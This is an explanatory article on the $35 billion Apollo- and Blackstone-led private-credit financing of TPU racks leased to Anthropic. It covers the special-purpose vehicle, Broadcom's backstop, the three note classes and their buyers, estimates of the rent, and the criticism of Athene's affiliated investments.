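# The $35 billion Apollo and Blackstone financing of Anthropic's computing capacity

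## What was agreed, by whom and when

In June 2026, a group of investors led by Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm, committed about $35 billion to buy AI chips that Google designs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, owns the chips and leases them for five years to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google and earns money on each one, promised to cover part of the loss, up to a cap, on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

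The money buys compute, the computing capacity used to train AI models and run them for users. Companies measure large amounts of compute in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power, because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips in this deal are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google for years used mostly for its own work. Broadcom uses the term XPU for any custom AI chip it develops with a customer, including the TPU. At this scale, chips come in racks, which are cabinets of chips and networking gear. The investors pay for the racks, and Anthropic rents them.

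The financing is private credit, which means investment funds and insurers lend the money outside the public bond market. Private lenders do not have to publish their contracts, so public information about this one comes mainly from Broadcom's securities filings, two press releases and reporters' conversations with people close to the talks.

### The parties

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, and its insurance arm, Athene, bought some of the debt. Another Apollo business, Atlas SP Partners, put in $0.8 billion of equity and so became the owner of the special-purpose company that borrows the money and holds the racks. The details about Athene and Atlas come from 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the debt alone at $34.5 billion. Adding Atlas's equity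 gives $35.3 billion, and both figures round to the $35 billion in the headlines. By the time the deal closed, other institutions had bought about half of the debt.

Blackstone, the largest manager of private investments, took part through its credit and insurance business. In their joint press release of 9 June, the companies describe Apollo and Blackstone as "initial anchor investors" but do not state how much each firm lent (Apollo, 2026).

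The banks mostly arranged the lending and found the lenders. The vehicle issued senior A1 and A2 notes, which it repays first, and junior B notes. Apollo (2026) lists the banks' roles in a second release. Wells Fargo coordinated the A1 notes with BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS, and a group of banks bought them. Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley placed the much larger A2 class with investors. Morgan Stanley was also lead adviser to Broadcom while selling notes that depended on Broadcom's promise, and Goldman Sachs also advised Apollo.

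Broadcom states in its quarterly report that it arranged for Apollo "to take on certain agreements to purchase AI racks", along with the related leases to a customer. It does not name the customer, which is plainly Anthropic. The wording suggests that the purchase agreements and the leases already existed and that Apollo took them over. Alongside the transfer, Broadcom gave its backstop, the promise to cover losses on the lease, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Broadcom did not lend the $35 billion. It also says it does not sell the racks; its chief executive, Hock Tan, answered "We only do chips" when asked about racks on Broadcom's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*.

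Google owns the TPU's architecture and software. Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom has provided credit support for the racks, and Google has done so for the buildings, which are financed separately. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of loans to five project companies, which are building data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Google has promised those lenders partial protection if the tenant stops paying rent. The $15.2 billion is not part of the $35 billion, though news accounts of Anthropic's expansion can easily conflate the two.

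The tenant in those buildings is Fluidstack, which operates computing sites for AI developers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that Fluidstack sets up, cables and tests the racks and handles repairs on site, so Anthropic need not manage physical servers. Anthropic therefore pays two rents, one to the vehicle for the racks and one to Fluidstack for the space and services.

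"A $35 billion deal with Anthropic" is therefore a loose description of the June financing. The borrower is the vehicle, the money goes to the sellers of equipment, and the lenders receive no Anthropic shares. Anthropic raised investment separately, announcing $65 billion of new funding at a valuation of $965 billion on 28 May, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026). In the June financing, Anthropic has committed to five years of rent, from which the vehicle is to pay interest and repay the debt. Neither press release about the financing quotes anyone from Anthropic.

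### From the first reports to the announcement

News of the deal came out over about a month, and descriptions of it changed. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) presented it as financing to help Broadcom develop AI chips. On 28 May, Bloomberg reported a package of about $36 billion in which investors would pay for TPUs, Anthropic would lease them, and Broadcom would back the largest portions. Reuters, relaying that report, said the arrangers wanted investors' orders that week. The two descriptions are compatible if Broadcom held the rack contracts before Apollo took them on, because a loan to pay for them would then have looked in early May like a loan to Broadcom.

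On 3 June Tan told analysts that Apollo was "currently" launching the first $35 billion. Around 5 June Bloomberg reported that the financing was complete; the Wallstreetcn article relaying its report is dated 6 June, Beijing time. But Broadcom's quarterly report dates the arrangement to 8 June, the following Monday. The most likely explanation is that the sale of the notes was settled by the end of one week and the contracts were signed at the start of the next, though none of the companies has said so explicitly.

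The public announcement came on Tuesday 9 June 2026, the date on both press releases. Many accounts give 10 June, when some outlets reported it; ServerNews' *Broadcom, Apollo и Blackstone запустили платформу AI XPV* (2026), for example, appeared late that evening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published an essay on 10 June calling for government power to block dangerous AI models.

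Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone devoted their joint release to the AI XPV Platform, a programme through which they hope to finance more than 20 GW of compute by the end of 2028. The $35 billion is its first transaction. They also name Fluidstack's sites as the destination of the racks. Apollo's own release focuses on the transaction and Apollo's leading role in it. Apollo adds that the investors provide the money on "a multi-year draw schedule", so the $35 billion is a commitment that they did not pay out in June. Epoch AI expects the lenders to release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with about $24 billion paid out by the summer of 2027.

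### Which capacity the money pays for

In both releases, the companies link the financing to a "previously announced" expansion of more than 1 GW for Anthropic, but they do not say which announcement they mean, and two could fit.

In October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would gain access to up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity coming online in 2026. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of the same day said that Anthropic would access about 3.5 GW of this through Broadcom, and that its use of the capacity depended on its "continued commercial success". On Broadcom's June earnings call, Tan described the April agreement as 5 GW.

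The dates show that the June financing is for the October capacity. Its racks begin to arrive in mid-2026, while the April capacity does not start until 2027. On the call, Tan distinguished more than 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026 from "another 5 gigawatts" starting the following year. AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's next quarterly call, likewise matches the $35 billion to a 1 GW deployment that was already under way. Broadcom did mention in its April filing that the parties were in talks with "certain operational and financial partners", but this was about the 2027 deployment. The first transaction on the platform does not pay for that deployment, though later ones may well do so.

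The chip numbers in the October agreement and the June financing still do not match. Patel and his co-authors wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic would rent 600,000 of the million TPUs in Google's own data centres and buy the other 400,000, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, for sites that Fluidstack would run. Only the 400,000 resemble what the vehicle is buying. At that price, each chip costs $25,000 with its share of the rack, so $35 billion would pay for 1.4 million chips, more than the whole October total. The 400,000 also look too few when measured by power, since two-fifths of "well over a gigawatt" is probably nearer half a gigawatt than one.

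Either the racks cost far more than SemiAnalysis estimated or Anthropic enlarged the part of the order meant for Fluidstack's sites. There is some evidence of a larger order. Tom's Hardware cites analysts at the bank Mizuho who expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026, twice the value of the original racks. Epoch AI connects the financing to Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The June financing therefore pays for the expansion that began with the October agreement, but it probably covers more directly leased equipment than anyone described at the time.

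### The claim to a record

In Apollo's release, Apollo partner Jamshid Ehsani calls the deal "the largest private financing ever executed". The phrase does not appear in the joint release. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a private company's sale of shares to investors is also a private financing, and Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, announced twelve days earlier, was nearly twice the size.

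Ehsani presumably meant private debt, for which the claim is much stronger. The largest of the five data-centre loans in Epoch AI's count is $5.7 billion, about a sixth of the $35 billion raised here. Even so, Bloomberg had expected the deal to be "one of the largest ever" in private credit, and the Wallstreetcn article on its completion also ranks it among the largest, calling it the largest only in chip financing. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone on a larger deal, to raise more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others.

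## How the lease and the company that owns the chips work

The vehicle exists only for this transaction, so its lenders have little to rely on except Anthropic's five years of rent and the racks themselves. Anthropic could have bought at least some of the equipment with the $65 billion it raised in May, but it mostly rents. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing. The racks in the June financing cost more than seventy times that much.

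### How the money moves

The leases come before the financing, because lenders want to know who will pay before they commit. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report in which it disclosed the deal, lists "5-year terms" for the lease obligations. The plural suggests that each batch of racks has its own five-year term, starting when Anthropic begins using it. If so, rent on the first racks ends in 2031 and rent on the last in 2032 or later.

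Once the leases were signed, the vehicle could raise its $34.5 billion of debt and $0.8 billion of equity. Atlas SP Partners, the Apollo business that provided the equity, also set up the vehicle, according to Quartz, which cites Bloomberg. Epoch AI's text calls the vehicle "AI XPV Platform", which is also the name of the whole programme, but one of its chart captions uses "AI Hardware XPV". The caption is more likely to be right, since a programme that plans many transactions would normally use a separate company for each.

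The 16 or so stages in which the vehicle draws the debt average about $2.2 billion each, and every stage follows the same steps:

1. A batch of racks is ready for delivery, and the vehicle calls on the lenders for the money to pay for it.
2. The vehicle pays the seller and becomes the owner of the racks.
3. The racks become collateral, which means the lenders have a claim on them if the vehicle cannot repay.
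4. Anthropic starts using the racks and paying rent on them.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay principal.

Drawing the money in stages saves interest. If the vehicle borrowed the full sum on the first day, at an average rate of about 6%, it would owe roughly $2.1 billion a year in interest before most of the racks brought in any rent. The stages also protect the lenders, who would have paid only for equipment that exists if deliveries stopped halfway.

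Epoch AI expects the stages to take "a little more than a year", while Apollo describes a "multi-year" schedule. Both can be true if the last racks arrive late in 2027 or in 2028. By then, the vehicle will have been collecting rent on the early racks for more than a year. If it uses that rent to repay principal straight away, its debt will never quite reach $34.5 billion.

The vehicle probably repays its debt gradually rather than in a single sum at the end. Broadcom states that its backstop will "decrease as the customer makes payments on its lease obligations", which fits gradual repayment better. But the rent may not cover the whole debt. *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, a Wallstreetcn article relaying the Financial Times, reports that the vehicle will repay the debt "mainly" from the lease. Any remainder would have to come from selling the racks or leasing them again after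 five years.

Atlas's equity matters most at that point. It makes up about 2.3% of the total. Atlas receives money only after the vehicle has paid every lender, but it owns whatever is left. If the rent repays all the debt and the racks then sell for 5% of their original price, the sale would bring in almost $1.8 billion, more than twice what Atlas invested. If the rent leaves a fifth of the debt unpaid, the racks must sell for about a fifth of their original price before Atlas gets anything from them. Broadcom's filing mentions no right for Anthropic to extend the lease or buy the racks at the end, though the lease may well contain one.

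### Who sells the racks

Accounts of the deal disagree about where the vehicle buys its equipment. Epoch AI writes at one point that Anthropic leases the systems "from Google", then explains that the vehicle buys them and leases them to Anthropic. Since the vehicle is the lessor, "from Google" is best read as describing whose chips they are. Broadcom is another possible seller. It lists racks among its products "in some cases", although Hock Tan told analysts that the company sells only chips. A third possibility is a manufacturer that buys the chips and assembles the racks. Many of Broadcom's chips pass through other companies before reaching their users, and one distributor accounted for 42% of its revenue in the quarter to May.

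Broadcom's filing describes the racks as based on accelerators Broadcom designed but does not name the seller. From the filing, it is reasonable to guess that Broadcom held the June purchase contracts and leases before Apollo took them over. The original holder had agreed both to buy the racks and to lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has a similar role elsewhere. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate equipment lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees. If Broadcom was also the original holder of the June contracts, that would explain why it was able to "arrange" their transfer to Apollo.

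The seller's identity matters less to the lenders than when it is paid. The seller receives its money when the racks arrive and does not depend on Anthropic's rent after that, except for Broadcom, which still does because of the backstop.

### Why the racks have a company of their own

A special-purpose company has three advantages over having Apollo's funds buy the racks directly or having Broadcom keep them and borrow against them.

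The vehicle owns the racks and the leases and owes only this debt. If another Apollo fund lost money, that fund's creditors would have no claim on the racks. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the vehicle would still own the racks, so its lenders would not have to share them with Anthropic's other creditors. This structure also protects Apollo, because the most that Atlas can lose as owner is its $0.8 billion.

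A separate company also lets the parties fix the order of repayment in advance. Holders of the senior notes are repaid first, holders of the junior notes second and Atlas last, so investors can choose their place in that order and know who will be repaid before them. A company with other businesses would have other creditors, such as suppliers, banks and bondholders, who might compete for the same money.

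The last advantage is that the arrangement limits Broadcom's risk. Broadcom's promise applies to one set of leases, takes effect if Anthropic defaults on them, and is capped at a stated maximum. A general guarantee would have exposed Broadcom to Anthropic's other debts as well. Epoch AI points out that the arrangement also lets Broadcom support the purchase without borrowing the full price itself.

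The structure determines who bears the loss if Anthropic fails, but it does not reduce the underlying risk. Anthropic is the vehicle's only tenant, whereas a firm that leases aircraft to thirty airlines can survive the failure of one because the other twenty-nine keep paying. Lenders accept this concentration because they can see exactly what they are relying on: Anthropic's rent, the resale price of the racks and, for most of them, Broadcom.

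### Four arrangements it resembles

News accounts have described the deal as a loan to Anthropic, an investment in the company or a leaseback. Day to day, Anthropic will use the racks much as it would use rented cloud computing. These arrangements differ in who owns the racks, who must pay, and what happens if demand for Anthropic's models falls.

| Arrangement | Who owns the racks | Who must pay | If demand falls |
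|---|---|---|---|
| The June lease | The vehicle | Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which repays the lenders | Anthropic still owes the rent |
| Loan to Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic repays the lenders directly | Anthropic still owes the debt but can sell the racks |
| Equity investment | Anthropic, if it spends the money on racks | Nobody | Investors' shares lose value |
| Sale and leaseback | Anthropic at first, then the buyer | Anthropic pays rent to the buyer | Anthropic still owes the rent but has already received the sale price |
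| Cloud contract | The cloud provider | Anthropic pays for a service | Depends on the notice period and any minimum payment |

The lease most closely resembles a loan. If the rent repays most of what the racks cost, Anthropic's payments will look much like loan instalments, and a drop in its sales will not reduce them. But the vehicle still owns the racks when the lease ends, whereas Anthropic would own them after repaying a loan. And if Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle has the claim against it for what it owes, so the lenders must seek repayment from the vehicle.

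Anthropic has an agreement with Broadcom that, unlike the June financing, is an ordinary loan. Under a contract effective from 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for the quarterly fees on the separate equipment lease. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, adds that the notes could become Anthropic shares and could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years. That commitment is more than three times as large as the June financing, and Reuters mentions it alongside the capacity that starts in 2027, so it is probably a different lease from the one in that financing. When it filed, Anthropic did not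 expect to issue any of the notes before its shares were listed.

An equity investment in Anthropic differs most from the June deal. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon held Anthropic preferred shares that it valued at $92.5 billion at the end of September. Amazon gains if Anthropic becomes more valuable and loses if it does not, and Anthropic does not have to repay the money. The vehicle's lenders, by contrast, receive the same interest whether Anthropic triples in value or merely survives. The $0.8 billion from Atlas is equity in the vehicle, not in Anthropic.

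In a sale and leaseback, a company sells something it already owns and rents it from the buyer, usually to raise cash. Broadcom's description of the Anthropic deal does not fit that definition. The contracts that Apollo took over already had the customer as tenant, so someone else was to own the racks from the start, and Anthropic did not receive a sale price. Cape Fear Advisors nevertheless use the language of a sale and leaseback in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, where they write that the vehicle "leases them back to Anthropic".

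Under a cloud contract, the customer buys computing as a service, and the provider owns the machines, runs them and decides when to replace them. Anthropic buys some of its compute this way from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so if Anthropic no longer needed the capacity, it could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. The June lease almost certainly costs less per year than the SpaceX contract and commits Anthropic for much longer.

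A cloud contract with a large minimum payment binds a customer about as tightly as a lease does. By 30 June Anthropic had agreed to about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases, on terms of up to twenty years, according to Global Data Center Hub's account of the prospectus. Even under such a contract, the cloud provider keeps the machines and has to decide what to do with them when better ones appear.

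Anthropic gives up some freedom to leave in exchange for more secure computing capacity. SpaceX can also cancel on ninety days' notice, which would leave Anthropic to replace a great deal of capacity quickly. A landlord normally has no such right while the tenant pays. That security matters to Anthropic, which states in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. Anthropic calls this approach "Anthropic Direct" in the prospectus. The company leases chips itself and houses them in sites that others run for it.

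### What the rent might come to

None of the companies has published the rent or the repayment schedule, so the following figures only illustrate their likely size.

Suppose that the vehicle borrows the full $34.5 billion on one day and repays it in five equal yearly sums, with interest at 6%. That rate is close to the average across the three classes of notes, weighted by size. The standard formula for a loan repaid in equal instalments gives

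34.5 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ 8.2

or about $8.2 billion a year. Over five years Anthropic would pay about $41 billion, of which $6.5 billion is interest.

If the vehicle instead expects to raise the last $6.9 billion, a fifth of the debt, by selling or re-leasing the racks, the rent can be lower. At 6%, $6.9 billion in five years is worth about $5.2 billion today, so the rent has to cover the remaining $29.3 billion, which takes about $7.0 billion a year.

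| End of year | Debt left if rent repays everything | Debt left if resale must repay $6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $29.6 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $24.4 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $18.9 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 5 | nil | $6.9 billion |

The assumption about resale affects the yearly payment far more than the interest rate does. Raising or lowering the rate by one percentage point changes the payment by only $0.2 billion, because most of each payment is principal. Leaving a fifth of the debt to be repaid by reselling the chips lowers the payment by $1.2 billion. Anthropic then pays less, but the investors depend more on the resale price of five-year-old chips.

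The real payments will start lower because the racks arrive in stages. When the vehicle has drawn $24 billion, rent in the first version would be about $5.7 billion a year. The rent may also include something for Atlas and for the vehicle's running costs. Anthropic also pays separate rent to Fluidstack, which is not included in these figures.

The rent of $8.2 billion a year would have taken nine-tenths of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion by Epoch AI's figures. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. By May 2026 it had passed $47 billion, and the rent's share had fallen to about 17%. Revenue actually earned is a more cautious measure. Global Data Center Hub reports from the prospectus that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Half a year's rent,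 $4.1 billion, is a quarter of that revenue.

Anthropic can therefore easily afford the rent at its present size, though it could not have done so when it made its plans in late 2025. The danger is that sales could fall while the rent stays the same. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to paying for compute for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. If annualised revenue fell to half its May level, the rent would equal about 35% of it.

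Anthropic would have other costs to cut first. It could give notice to SpaceX and save $15 billion a year, nearly twice the rent in this example, while keeping the TPUs. That should reassure the vehicle's lenders somewhat, but Anthropic would have many other landlords to pay in a bad year. At the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

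## The three classes of debt and who bought them

The vehicle repays its senior A1 and A2 notes before its junior B notes. This order, called seniority, matters mainly if Anthropic stops paying its rent, because the A1 and A2 noteholders then have first claim on whatever money is left.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it. The vehicle owes $30 billion to holders of the senior A1 and A2 notes and $4.5 billion to holders of the junior B notes. If selling the racks raises $32 billion, the senior holders get all their money and the B holders share the remaining $2 billion, or 44 cents for every dollar they lent. If the sale raises $27 billion, the B holders get nothing and the senior holders are $3 billion short, which is the kind of loss Broadcom has promised to cover.

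| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Reported buyers | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Athene | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |

Lenders price riskier debt relative to Treasury yields, the rates at which the US government borrows. The B notes and Atlas's $0.8 billion of equity would absorb the first $5.3 billion of losses, or 15% of the money raised, before the senior holders needed Broadcom.

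People familiar with the deal gave these terms to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and other outlets repeated their reports. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Broadcom's $29 billion maximum appears in a company filing, but the sizes and rates of the notes do not.

Secondhand reports disagree about the price of the B notes. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the vehicle issued them at par, or 100 cents per dollar of debt. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors paid 98 to 99 cents, depending on how much they committed. Both could be right if par was the official price and the discount was in effect a fee for committing. If the vehicle repaid the notes in one sum after five years, buying at 98 cents would raise the return from 8.5% to about 9% a year.

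The other differences look like rounding or mistakes. SentiSense's *Apollo and Blackstone Provide $35B Chip Financing for Anthropic AI Expansion* lists A2 at $24–25 billion, but only $24 billion fits the reported total of $34.5 billion. 李, citing the Financial Times, lists A1 at $0.6 billion, which is evidently a misplaced decimal point.

### What the money costs

If Treasuries yield 4%, A1 pays 5%, and the yearly interest on the fully drawn debt is as follows.

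| Class | Amount | Rate | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 5% | $0.30 billion |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | $1.38 billion |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | $0.38 billion |
| All debt | $34.5 billion | 5.98% | $2.06 billion |

The assumption about Treasuries matters little because it affects only A1. Raising or lowering it by one percentage point changes the total by $60 million a year.

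It is unclear why the banks accepted a lower rate than the institutions, since A1 does not rank ahead of A2 in any account of the deal and Broadcom backs both. Possible reasons are that the vehicle will repay the banks sooner and that the banks hoped for other business from the companies involved.

Investors charged 8.5% on the B notes, which rely on Anthropic and the racks without Broadcom's backing. If the vehicle had paid that rate on all its debt, interest would have come to $2.93 billion a year, $0.87 billion more than it actually pays. Broadcom's backstop would account for only part of that difference, and Epoch AI treats the gap between the A2 and B rates as an upper bound on the backstop's value. A2 has two protections that B lacks, since Broadcom backs it and the vehicle repays it first. Even without Broadcom, a senior note would be safer than a B note and would pay less than 8.5%.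 If investors had accepted 7% on an A2 note without a backstop, for example, Broadcom's promise would be saving 1.25 percentage points on that class, or $0.3 billion a year, while the full gap between the A2 and B rates comes to $0.66 billion.

The 8.5% rate attracted $4.5 billion, but nobody knows what rate would have attracted $30 billion more on the same terms. Some A2 investors might have refused to lend without Broadcom's backstop at any rate the vehicle could afford. Epoch AI's bound therefore holds for the price of the debt, but the backstop may have mattered more for the amount borrowed. Buyers of the B notes also had limited information. The Paypers reports that investors in the deal did not see Anthropic's accounts early, and the company's prospectus came out only in October.

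### Why an insurer buys such notes

Athene, the only A2 buyer that reporters have named, mainly sells annuities. Customers hand over savings, and Athene promises them a return or an income for years. Athene profits when its investments earn more than it has promised to pay. It therefore wants debt that pays a predictable rate, is unlikely to default and does not let the borrower repay early when rates fall. 董 similarly attributes the sale of A2 to insurers' liking for high-quality debt that matches their long-term obligations.

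They also want to earn more than ordinary bonds pay. Athene's *“Affiliated” & “Related Party” Assets* (2026), a presentation defending its investments, compares how much more interest different kinds of debt paid than Treasuries in April. Publicly traded company bonds rated BBB, near the bottom of the range that investors consider safe, paid 1.05 percentage points more. Debt that Apollo arranged privately for highly rated companies paid 2 to 3 points more. With Treasuries at 4%, A2 pays 1.75 points more. On a holding of $1 billion, that is $7 million a year more than the BBB bonds, but less than Athene says it usually earns from private lending. Broadcom's support made the notes safer, so the buyers accepted a lower rate.

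The notes also had to carry a suitable credit rating, which is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB- count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Agencies publish most ratings of large companies' bonds, but they give a private rating only to the borrower, the investors and the regulators who need it. 董 reports that A1 and A2 received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. The accounts of the deal do not name the agency or give the exact grade.

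For an insurer, the rating also affects how much of its own capital it must set aside against losses. Lucas explains in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that American insurers file private ratings with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. The insurer needs more capital for a note with a lower rating, so a high rating can make a note worth buying even if its interest rate is modest.

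Some prospective investors declined because the vehicle would borrow the money in stages, according to The Paypers. An investor who commits $160 million to a loan that the vehicle draws in 16 equal parts lends $10 million at a time. For the first year or so, that investor earns full interest on only part of the commitment and has to keep the rest available. Athene may have found this easier to accept because it constantly takes in new annuity money that it has to invest.

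### Apollo on both sides

Apollo's roles as lead lender, owner of the vehicle and parent of one of the buyers create conflicting interests. A seller of notes wants a low interest rate and a quick sale, while a buyer wants a high rate and time to study the risk. A quarter of a percentage point on A2 is worth $60 million a year. A higher rate gives that money to noteholders such as Athene, while a lower rate either reduces Anthropic's rent or leaves more for Atlas.

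Apollo also has a strong interest in arranging more loans. On Apollo's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management told analysts that "almost everything starts with origination", meaning arranging new loans and investments. Apollo originated $74 billion in the quarter without counting the Broadcom deal, which management called the largest origination ever in its sector. The deal is nearly half the size of everything else Apollo originated that quarter. Press reports said the financing was complete in early June, but Apollo, which records deals when they close, did not include it in the June quarter. Perhaps Apollo does not count a commitment as closed until it has paid out the money.

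Apollo has divided a deal this way before. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit* (2025) described Fox Hedge, an Apollo vehicle that held loans, other debt and stakes in Apollo's own funds. Fox Hedge issued senior and junior notes with private ratings as high as AA-. Athene bought much of the senior debt through funds run by outside managers, and Apollo kept part of the unrated equity. Athene would have needed far more capital to hold that equity itself. In the June financing, Athene likewise bought senior notes while another Apollo business took the equity, although nobody involved has cited capital rules as the reason. The June vehicle is easier to assess than Fox Hedge because it owns one kind of equipment with one tenant, and a large company outside Apollo supports its senior notes.

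Critics of Athene object first that outsiders struggle to see what it owns. Cape Fear Advisors expect Athene's ordinary accounts to group the June notes with similar securities, without naming Anthropic or the vehicle. They refer readers to Rod Dubitsky, who studies the more detailed accounts Athene files with insurance regulators and has published a series of critical articles, including "Inside Athene's Nesting Dolls". They say he examines individual holdings and how rating agencies judge a guarantee in light of the company that gives it. The rating on A1 and A2 depends largely on that judgement.

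Another critic, Nick Nemeth, wrote an open letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives in March 2026 about one of these filings, which runs to 9,612 pages according to tscsw's *Eat The Pension*. Nemeth thinks Athene resembles a badly run bank, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Credit Foe Roasts Athene's Annual Statement* (2026). Insurers have long rejected the comparison. A bank's depositors can usually withdraw their money at once, while annuity holders normally pay a penalty for leaving early, so an insurer is less likely to have to sell its assets in a hurry. The penalties reduce the risk of a sudden run on Athene, but they don't help much if its assets lose value.

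More broadly, Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, accused insurers of "ratings arbitrage", choosing whichever agency gives the most favourable grade, and compared it with what banks did before the 2008 financial crisis. InsuranceNewsNet's *Apollo CEO fires back at UBS chair over 'systemic risk' comments* reports that Kelleher also saw "a looming systemic risk" in insurance because of weak regulation. Athene's own figures give the concern about ratings some basis. Its presentation lists fifteen private investment-grade holdings classed as "affiliated" with Apollo, worth $17.1 billion. Nine have two ratings and two have three, but four, including Fox Hedge, have only one. A single rating does not prove that anyone shopped for it, but investors have no second rating to compare it with.

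Apollo's main reply is that "affiliated" describes an asset's origin, not its quality. Apollo originated about $283 billion of Athene's $387 billion of investments, but only $66 billion meets American insurance regulators' definition of "affiliate". In Apollo's *Don't Judge an Asset by Its Label*, Mike Downing and Bogdan Ignaschenko discuss a case in which Athene owns half of an asset and other insurers own the rest. Athene has to report its half as affiliated and the other insurers don't, even though they all hold the same asset.

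They are right about the label, but critics also worry about who decides to buy. Athene and the firm that sells it the notes have the same parent, and a manager on one side may be reluctant to reject a deal that matters to the other. Athene responds that Apollo's shareholders own the insurer and would suffer if it bought bad assets. Athene has $35 billion of regulatory capital, about 9% of its investments, and losses would reduce that capital before they threatened annuity holders. Apollo therefore has a reason to be careful, but it also earns money by arranging and selling deals, and it could gain from one that turned out badly for Athene.

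The best check on the price is whether outsiders will pay it. Other institutions bought about half of the June debt, compared with an average of 26% for the fifteen affiliated holdings on Athene's list. The figure was 49% for Athene's stake in an Intel chip factory in Ireland. Intel bought that stake back in April 2026, which earned Athene a gain of $673 million. The June figure may slightly overstate outside demand for A2 and B. If it includes the $6 billion of A1 notes that went to banks, outsiders bought only about 40% of those two classes. Even 40% suggests that Apollo did not simply set a price and have its own insurer accept it.

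Nobody has published the size of Athene's purchase, but if outsiders took half the debt, Apollo, Athene, Blackstone and their other funds kept about $17 billion between them. That whole amount would be less than 5% of Athene's investments but almost half of its regulatory capital. Athene must have bought less than that, since Blackstone and Apollo's other funds also took part. The largest holding on the affiliated list, the Intel stake, was $4.8 billion.

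Moody's (2025) noted in a report on the life insurance industry that some insurers have large exposures to a single borrower in private credit. In a separate, mostly favourable assessment of Athene, Moody's (2025) considered the company's capital position very good but noted that it holds more private asset-backed debt than other insurers do.

### What regulators can do

In June 2026, the month of the financing, the NAIC was already reviewing insurers' investments in data centres. Lucas, citing the Financial Times, reports that NAIC staff were looking at tenants' creditworthiness, the terms on which they could leave and the builders' record of delays. The accounts of the review mention only data centres, but a tenant's creditworthiness and exit terms matter just as much for Anthropic's lease of the racks. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met state regulators to discuss life insurers'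 growing private investments. The Treasury said afterwards that he wanted regulation that "encourages innovation while appropriately managing risk".

Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own assessment by more than three grades. If the A2 notes were rated BBB+, for example, the NAIC would have to judge them speculative-grade before it could override the rating. Athene would then need to hold more capital against the notes, and other insurers would have less reason to buy them.

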